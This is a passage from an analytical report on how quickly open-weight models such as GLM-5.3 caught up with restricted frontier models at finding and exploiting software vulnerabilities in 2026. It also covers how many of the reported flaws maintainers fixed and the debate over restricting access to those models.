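| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Release of Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Release of a similar open-weight model, June 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.3 | American frontier at a similar level | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Release of a closed model with similar results | Release of GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Closed models handling tasks of a given length | Open models handling tasks of that length | 5.7 months |
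| Epoch AI | Closed frontier at a given score on its cyber index | GLM-5.3 at that score | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues, benchmarks | Record scores by closed models on 12 benchmarks | Similar scores by open-weight models | About 8 months |
| Lbath and colleagues, real software | First documented agent with mostly correct findings, June 2025 | First open-weight equivalent, April 2026 | 10 months |
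| Lbath and colleagues, real software | First documented agent with expert accuracy, August 2025 | First open-weight equivalent, October 2026 | 14 months |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the lag as a range because it depends on the task. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model on 70 short tasks, but only a seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks. The institute trusts the second comparison less because it used fewer simulations. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

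Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, which can give a different result from a single exploitation test. How GLM-5.3 compares with Mythos Preview also depends on the date from which the six to seven months are counted back. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement gives January or February, when no closed model at Mythos Preview's level was available, so GLM-5.3 would still be short of that level. Counting back from October, when Barry published the estimate, gives roughly the date Mythos Preview came out, so the two models would be about level.

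Lbath and colleagues' figures for real software are longer because they run until someone has used a model successfully and published the result. The 14-month figure ends with a test in October, in which 94.5 per cent of the reports from a harness running DeepSeek V4 Pro were correct. AISI's comparison implies that this model came out in about April. If someone had run the test then, the lag would have been about eight months. Lbath and colleagues therefore treat these figures as upper bounds.

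The most relevant period for judging the restriction on Mythos Preview runs from the day partners received it to the day anyone could download a model with similar abilities. For exploitation, that period was nearly five months, if Anthropic's comparison is right. For accurate searching in heavily audited code, no downloadable model had been documented as a match by early November, seven months after partners received Mythos Preview.

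The other estimates can't simply be extended to predict when an open-weight model will match the next restricted one. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend among closed models, which would have reached its level only in November 2026. An open-weight model trailing that trend by four to seven months, as AISI estimated, would have matched Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. GLM-5.3 came close in August 2026. AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight developers would repeat Mythos Preview's jump, and Z.ai apparently repeated most of it much sooner than the trend implied.

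Attackers can also make up for a weaker model by spending more. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research measured progress by the length of hacking tasks that models could complete, in hours of human work. That length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. A lag of 5.7 months therefore means that open models could handle tasks about half as long. But when the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the measured rate of progress, that equals

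$$5.7\times\log_2\frac{10.5}{3.1}\approx 10\text{ months}$$

So, at least for this model, increasing the budget fivefold made more difference than the whole lag. An open-weight model might gain less from a larger budget, but it is cheaper to run. AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6 on tasks that both models solved every time.

The length of the lag also affects the result of Commey's formula for a head start. If defenders need six months and public release comes after six months, Commey's assumed rate for attackers gives defenders a 52 per cent chance of finishing first. The chance falls to about 47 per cent if attackers take eight months on average, and to about 39 per cent if they take 4.7. Cutting the defenders' time to three months raises that last figure to about 59 per cent, which suggests that defenders' speed matters more than the disagreement between these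 estimates of the lag. However, one model's arrival is a poor basis for an average.

### Practice, copying or published hints

Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's new skills to post-training, in which developers train a model on particular tasks after it has learned to predict text. Axios reports that the company deliberately improved the model's ability to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai's launch post, as quoted by KrASIA, instead calls the cyber abilities "emergent", which usually means that they appeared without specific training. Both could be partly true. GLM-5.3 also improved at ordinary software engineering, placing second in an independent ranking where its predecessor was fifth, and a model that programs better may learn more from practising exploits.

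If the skills came mainly from better programming, any developer would have found them hard to avoid, and keeping Mythos Preview's findings secret would have made little difference. If they came mainly from practice, the supply of practice material matters. Published vulnerabilities are useful practice material because a flawed program and its repaired version give a developer a task with a checkable answer, but many were already available. The CVE list contains about 304,000 records published since 2018. Even if Anthropic had disclosed all 7,349 entries in its ledger, they would equal only about 2 per cent of that number, though Mythos Preview's findings might still be unusually instructive examples.

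Another possibility is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

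People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that one unnamed American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. None of these statements shows how much of GLM-5.3's skill at exploitation came from distillation.

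The benchmark scores suggest that copying public models doesn't fully explain how GLM-5.3 caught up. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored about 40 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, while Z.ai reports 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3. Different test set-ups could account for some of the gap. A model can surpass its teacher if developers first distil general programming skill into it and then train it through practice. Z.ai might also have learned from newer closed models than the ones CAISI tested.

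Restricting a model makes distillation harder because outsiders can't collect its answers. Even Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, passed requests about hacking to the weaker Opus 4.8. If distillation is an important route to catching up, restriction slows the spread of the general skill as well as keeping particular exploits from attackers. It slows developers much less if they catch up mainly through their own training. One executive argued in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that chip shortages could slow them too, but GLM-5.3 appeared less than two months after that article.

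Knowing where to look can't explain GLM-5.3's results on ExploitBench, since every model receives the flaw and the patch, but it could have helped on tests of finding flaws. Irregular inserted vulnerabilities into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to identify them. Pogorelec reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can notice what has changed, much as a person can by comparing patched and unpatched versions.

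Memorised code would help less in a search for new vulnerabilities, because the version the model remembers has the flaw too. It could help with an n-day if the training data included the repaired code, and it could inflate scores on benchmarks of old flaws. But Irregular saw closed models use memorised code as well, so memorisation alone doesn't explain how an open-weight model caught up with them. In some of GLM-5.3's runs, the memorised code only supported a finding the model had already made.

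### Whether publication shortened the lag

Determining whether Anthropic's publications helped Z.ai would require an estimate of when GLM-5.3 would have reached the same level without them. Even an exact figure for the lag would not be enough, because distillation, practice and general progress could all produce a lag of four or five months without any contribution from published flaws.

The lag was also shrinking before Mythos Preview's findings could have had much effect. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released at about the same time as Anthropic's announcement, was only five months behind on the short tasks. Its developers would have done most of the training before they could read about Mythos Preview's findings.

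If the publications had especially helped open-weight developers with hacking, one might expect them to catch up faster there than in other subjects. The evidence is mixed. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026, compared with six to seven months on its cyber index. CAISI found a smaller lag in cyber for GLM-5.2, whose cyber abilities matched those of a model from February, while its general abilities matched those of a model from December.

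A better test would compare successive open-weight models on the kinds of flaw Anthropic described and on equally difficult kinds it did not describe. If performance improved much more on the described kinds after April, the publications would be a likely cause. Training two otherwise identical models, only one of them on the write-ups, would give a clearer answer, but it would be expensive and would still not show what Z.ai did.

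Anthropic's announcement may also have helped in a way that such tests would miss. Every developer learned from it that a model could build sophisticated exploits unaided, and that governments and large companies would take notice. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted-access approach that Mythos represented. Z.ai might have trained for cyber tasks anyway, but a competitor has more reason to fund the attempt when it knows the goal is achievable, even if it never learns where any of the flaws were.

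## What was fixed during the months of restricted access

A delay of a few months protects people only if software makers fix flaws in the meantime. In 2026 a few large companies fixed flaws in their own products far faster than before. But most of the flaws that AI companies reported to outside maintainers were still unfixed in November.

### Companies that repaired their own code

Lbath and colleagues report that Mozilla, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft all shipped fixes for their own code at many times their earlier rates. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). In May, Anthropic wrote that the latest release from another of its partners, the security company Palo Alto Networks, contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle,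 also a partner, was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

The CVE list shows the same pattern. Records that makers issue for their own software grew by a factor of 2.8 in 2026, after growing by a factor of at most 1.3 a year since 2019. Records from third parties, such as researchers and reward programmes, grew by a factor of only 1.6, although they had been growing faster than the makers' since 2022. Makers could always read their own code, so Lbath and colleagues infer that makers have gained the most from AI searches so far.

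A company that scans its own code can ask the people who wrote it whether a suspected flaw is real, and it doesn't have to persuade anyone else to fix it. Chrome has also become somewhat quicker at fixing flaws reported by outsiders, with a median of 50 days in 2020–23 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Flaws whose reports credit an AI system were fixed in 16 to 26 days. Those reports may have been clearer or more urgent, so AI may not be why they were fixed faster.

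It is hard to say how much of this repair work depended on restricted access. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview on Firefox, but Google has its own models and everyone could use Claude Opus 4.6, which was already finding serious flaws. The number of fixes also doesn't show how many flaws are left.

### What outside maintainers fixed

By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, and 629 of the flaws (12 per cent) had a fix, according to Anthropic's dashboard. The share was much higher for flaws that an outside security firm had reviewed first. Lbath and colleagues compare Anthropic's results with those of other programmes, some of which predate AI searches.

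| Programme | How it reports flaws | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Selected reports | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, Google's human researchers, 2019–21 | Selected reports | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service | Built into the maintainers' own work | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% within 90 days |
| syzbot, an automated tester for the Linux kernel | In bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% within 90 days |
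| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Syzbot's figures show that maintainers were already leaving most bulk reports unfixed before AI models could find flaws. But the programmes also differ in what software they search and how old, serious and accurate their reports are, so the way they send reports may not explain the whole gap.

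Many of Anthropic's reports were recent. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May and knew of fixes for 97, according to a message on Openwall (2026), so more than two-thirds of the reports in the November count came later. But lack of time can't fully explain why so many flaws remained unfixed. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of those flaws would still have been open more than five months later. That share could be lower if many of the May reports were duplicates, which Anthropic later stopped counting.

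Some of the reports also described no vulnerability. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 covered by his public tally, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor ones and nine were still awaiting assessment. By contrast, the maintainers of the wolfSSL cryptography library confirmed 97 per cent of the AI-written reports they received. Severity ratings were unreliable too. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared how Claude and the maintainers rated the same findings. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. When nearly every finding is rated urgent, the ratings give maintainers little help in deciding what to repair first.

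Many confirmed flaws were not reported to maintainers during these months. Security firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the findings they reviewed to maintainers. The difference of about 4,100 includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers already knew about, but Anthropic acknowledges on the dashboard that many confirmed flaws were waiting because of limited capacity to report them. Maintainers who hadn't heard about a flaw could not use the head start to fix it.

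In October Anthropic tried to get round this bottleneck with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to maintainers who ask for them, without a human checking them first. This leaves the checking to the maintainers, who are often short of time already. curl has changed its rules in response to the large number of reports from all sources. Since 26 October, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes, it has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, so it no longer keeps those flaws under embargo.

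AI models can both find flaws and write fixes, which may eventually ease the shortage. OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair system for selected partners, had to withdraw only 0.53 per cent of its fixes, according to Lbath and colleagues. In another programme, maintainers accepted 69 per cent of the patches they were offered. But there is less evidence on repair than on any other part of this work, because few developers publish how many of their models' patches hold up.

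### Why one count says 217 and another 629

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that maintainers had fixed only 217 of the flaws Anthropic found, about a third of the 629 fixed flaws shown on Anthropic's dashboard. Both figures come from Anthropic's site and have the same date. The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, while VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. KIberblick compared the two and found that the 629 include the 217.

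The other 412 are almost certainly in the ledger under a different label. Besides the 217, the ledger lists 4,866 findings as reported to maintainers but not fixed. The total, 5,083, is almost exactly the dashboard's count of all reported flaws. So the 4,866 that Poireault contrasts with the 217 probably include about 412 flaws that already have a fix.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "patched upstream" but not "fixed", so the reason for the different labels is uncertain, though a delay in publication is a likely cause. Anthropic names a project in the ledger only after the flaw's disclosure window closes, and Garrity could name the projects for all 202 entries marked "fixed" in September. This suggests that Anthropic marks a flaw "fixed" only when it publishes the details, which its policy allows 45 days after a patch. But the policy alone can't explain the gap, because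 the dashboard already counted 421 patched flaws in early September and only 217 entries were marked "fixed" eight weeks later. Anthropic also updates the ledger rarely and in large batches.

| Date in 2026 | Dashboard: patched | Ledger: marked fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May to June | 97 | 27 |
| Early September | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 629 | 217 |

The dashboard shows 208 more fixes over the two months. VulnCheck concludes that fixes have stalled because the last two ledger figures differ by only 15. The broader criticism still holds, because reports grew much faster than fixes. The number of reported flaws without a fix rose from about 1,900 in September to about 4,450 in November.

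VulnCheck also divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings, which makes the result look worse than it is. Most of those findings are candidates that no human has reviewed and no maintainer has seen. Dividing by the 5,087 findings that maintainers received would be fairer.

VulnCheck reports that ledger entries marked "duplicate" rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of its own, so the increase doesn't support VulnCheck's interpretation that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. Garrity's list of 18 flaws that makers had fixed before Anthropic reported them is better evidence of independent discovery.

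### Repair times and the length of the delay

In general, software makers have not become faster at fixing the flaws that outsiders report. Lbath and colleagues examined a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers. The median time from a report to a released fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. The most recent figure is 148 days, but it covers only 28 fixes over six weeks.

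Repairs take three to four months, so a restriction that delays attackers by four to eight months leaves little time to spare. Mythos Preview's partners had access to it for about 143 days before anyone could download GLM-5.3. For a typical repair to be ready in that time, the software's maker needed the report within the first 24 to 47 days, so the deadline fell between 1 and 24 May. Fewer than a third of the reports Anthropic had made by November went out that early. With an eight-month delay, the deadline would have been in August.

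Even this is optimistic, because the median covers only flaws that makers fixed, and users then have to install the update. But Chrome took less than four weeks to fix flaws from reports that credit an AI system, so a well-staffed maker could have fixed flaws reported as late as July.

Makers seem to work to the deadline they are given. The Zero Day Initiative allows 120 days, and the yearly medians are all just under that. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's own deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic explains that AI can help write fixes and that the company is seeing others rediscover more flaws, though it gives no rate. It no longer expects a flaw to stay private for 90 days.

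This is an admission that withholding a model doesn't keep its findings secret for long. The new deadline may speed up software makers with staff to spare, but an overloaded volunteer may miss it, and then the details become public before users have a fix. Anthropic promises more time for critical infrastructure and for other software that is slow to repair. It has also let some serious flaws that the restricted model found run past the old 90-day limit without publishing them. It is giving their maintainers another 30 days and will then publish the reports whether or not the flaws have been fixed.

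### Who finds flaws now

Lbath and colleagues count 89,749 published flaws (CVE records) from January to October 2026, more than double the 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly figure nearly quadrupled, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October.

More people are also finding flaws. The records credit 10,326 different finders in those ten months, compared with 3,987 a year earlier. People or organisations credited for the first time received 70 per cent of the credits. That share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it was 51 per cent. Lbath and colleagues suggest that better public and open-weight models have enabled people without a track record to find flaws.

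If that is right, restricting the strongest model did not keep newcomers from finding flaws. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to only about 200 organisations by June, so most of the new finders probably used something else. But the flaws they found may have been easier to find. A credit also doesn't show whether the finder was a beginner, since makers publishing many more flaws in their own products may be naming experienced staff for the first time.

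The supply of flaws shows no sign of running out. Where the age of the code is known, finders reported serious flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often between July and October as in 2025. Most of that increase comes from the general rise in reports, and outside the Linux kernel the age is known for only 2 or 3 per cent of records. Even so, these figures give little support to the hope that a few months of private searching will clear out the old flaws. The share of records rated high or critical also rose, from 46 per cent in 2025 to 56 per cent between July and October.

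None of these trends can be traced to a particular model. Only 43 per cent of the 2026 records name a finder, and 2,290, less than 3 per cent of the total, credit an AI system. Many finders who used AI presumably didn't mention it. VulnCheck attributes 442 of the year's 93,450 records to Anthropic, or about 0.5 per cent, and some of those came from Claude models other than Mythos Preview. As KIberblick points out, neither count includes flaws that the partners found in their own products and fixed quietly. The data therefore can't show how many flaws the restricted model helped to remove.

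### Attacks in the autumn

Available records showed no clear acceleration in attacks by the summer, but official warnings became more serious in the autumn. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that on 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns, under way since at least October, against critical infrastructure around the world.

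The rise began soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, and the release may have contributed to it. The British centre said that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, but it also mentioned illicitly resold access to models, which an open-weight release doesn't explain. Open-weight models released earlier in the year and the rapid growth in published flaws could also have contributed, and investigators may have become better at recognising AI-assisted attacks.

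The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they were not new kinds of attack. The centre judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen. That suggests most of them did not depend on finding secret flaws or writing difficult exploits, the abilities for which Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview. Keeping that model private would have done little to stop attackers from breaking into systems that nobody had updated.

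Attackers have made little visible use of the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck knows of attacks on two of the 442 published flaws. This is reassuring about those flaws, but it is not evidence about the thousands that are still secret, or about attacks that nobody has noticed.

Lbath and colleagues find confirmed cases of attackers using AI agents, including a campaign that broke into online retailers. But they know of no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to such agents. An attacked company can often tell which flaw the intruder used, but seldom which model wrote the exploit. Until investigators can identify the model more often, they cannot tell from a rise in attacks whether a restriction failed or prevented a larger rise.

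### The dispute over access

In April, Anthropic had justified the head start by warning that the consequences "could be severe" once similar abilities spread. Companies with their own security teams used the time well, but most open-source maintainers who received Anthropic's reports had not fixed the flaws by the time GLM-5.3 came out.

A reader comment on Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* quotes Bruce Schneier, who had seen the problem by June, complaining that "almost none of them has been patched". Slow repair doesn't show that Anthropic should have released the model sooner, because the same maintainers would have had the same unfixed flaws and attackers would have had a better tool for finding them. If anything, slow repair is a reason to want a longer delay, which Anthropic could not have provided because other developers decide when to release their own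 models.

Some security leaders took the opposite view when the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June. They called for an end to the controls, arguing that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage (iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*). This was a strong argument against the controls, because they led Anthropic to switch the models off for everyone, including its partners. It is weaker against Anthropic's own restriction, which gave selected defenders a tool that attackers lacked. Defenders whom Anthropic did not select still had a reason to complain, since they had only the same public models as attackers.

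Wider access would help those defenders only as far as they can act on what they find. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts see repair as the bottleneck. Another thousand people searching the same open-source projects could make it worse. Giving the model to those projects' maintainers makes more sense, because they can check the findings and fix the bugs themselves. The large companies' results support this, although a volunteer with a strong model still lacks a large company's staff.

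Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. The June shutdown strengthens this argument, because nobody can switch off a model that a defender has already downloaded. A team can also run a downloaded model on private code without sending that code to an outside company. But attackers get the same model on the same day, and early reports from Britain suggest that they are using open models. No comparable count exists of flaws that small teams have repaired with GLM-5.3, so the benefit Z.ai promised is harder to see than the harm.

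Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had come out as an open-weight model in April. By then, GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and had been out for more than a month, and little had visibly changed. He expected more incidents, but thought they would look like existing trends speeding up rather than a new level of danger.

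A run of critical disclosures followed, including PHP2Shell, and some people called the run "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his argument but admits to being nervous about it. He expects an expensive and disruptive change in how companies maintain software, and is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for that. He also gives more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe. He points out that a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox attack that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, for instance, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious page.

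GLM-5.3's release is the closest thing to a test of Lambert's claim, but it is an imperfect one. By the end of August, the makers of the main browsers and Windows had had months to fix their products, so a release in April could have done more damage to those products. The difference is smaller for the open-source projects on Anthropic's list, which had fixed only about 420 of the reported flaws by early September. If a comparable model did not cause a disaster while most of those flaws were unfixed, an April release might not have caused one through them either. A month was also too short to judge by, and Lambert wrote before the British and American warnings.

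Lbath and colleagues conclude that restricting frontier models delays the spread of these abilities "by months only" and that defenders should assume attackers already have them. They rate the evidence for access controls as weak because nobody has measured whether the controls reduce misuse. Better evidence supports older measures that limit the number of flaws or the damage they do. As Google wrote more of Android in programming languages that prevent memory errors, the share of Android's vulnerabilities they caused fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to below 20 per cent in 2025.

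Those measures take years, but a few months' warning can still help someone who is ready to use it. Lbath and colleagues advise organisations with early access to a restricted model to search their most exposed code first. They also want funders to pay for review and repairs before paying for more findings. Anthropic, for example, has about 4,100 confirmed findings that it has not reported.
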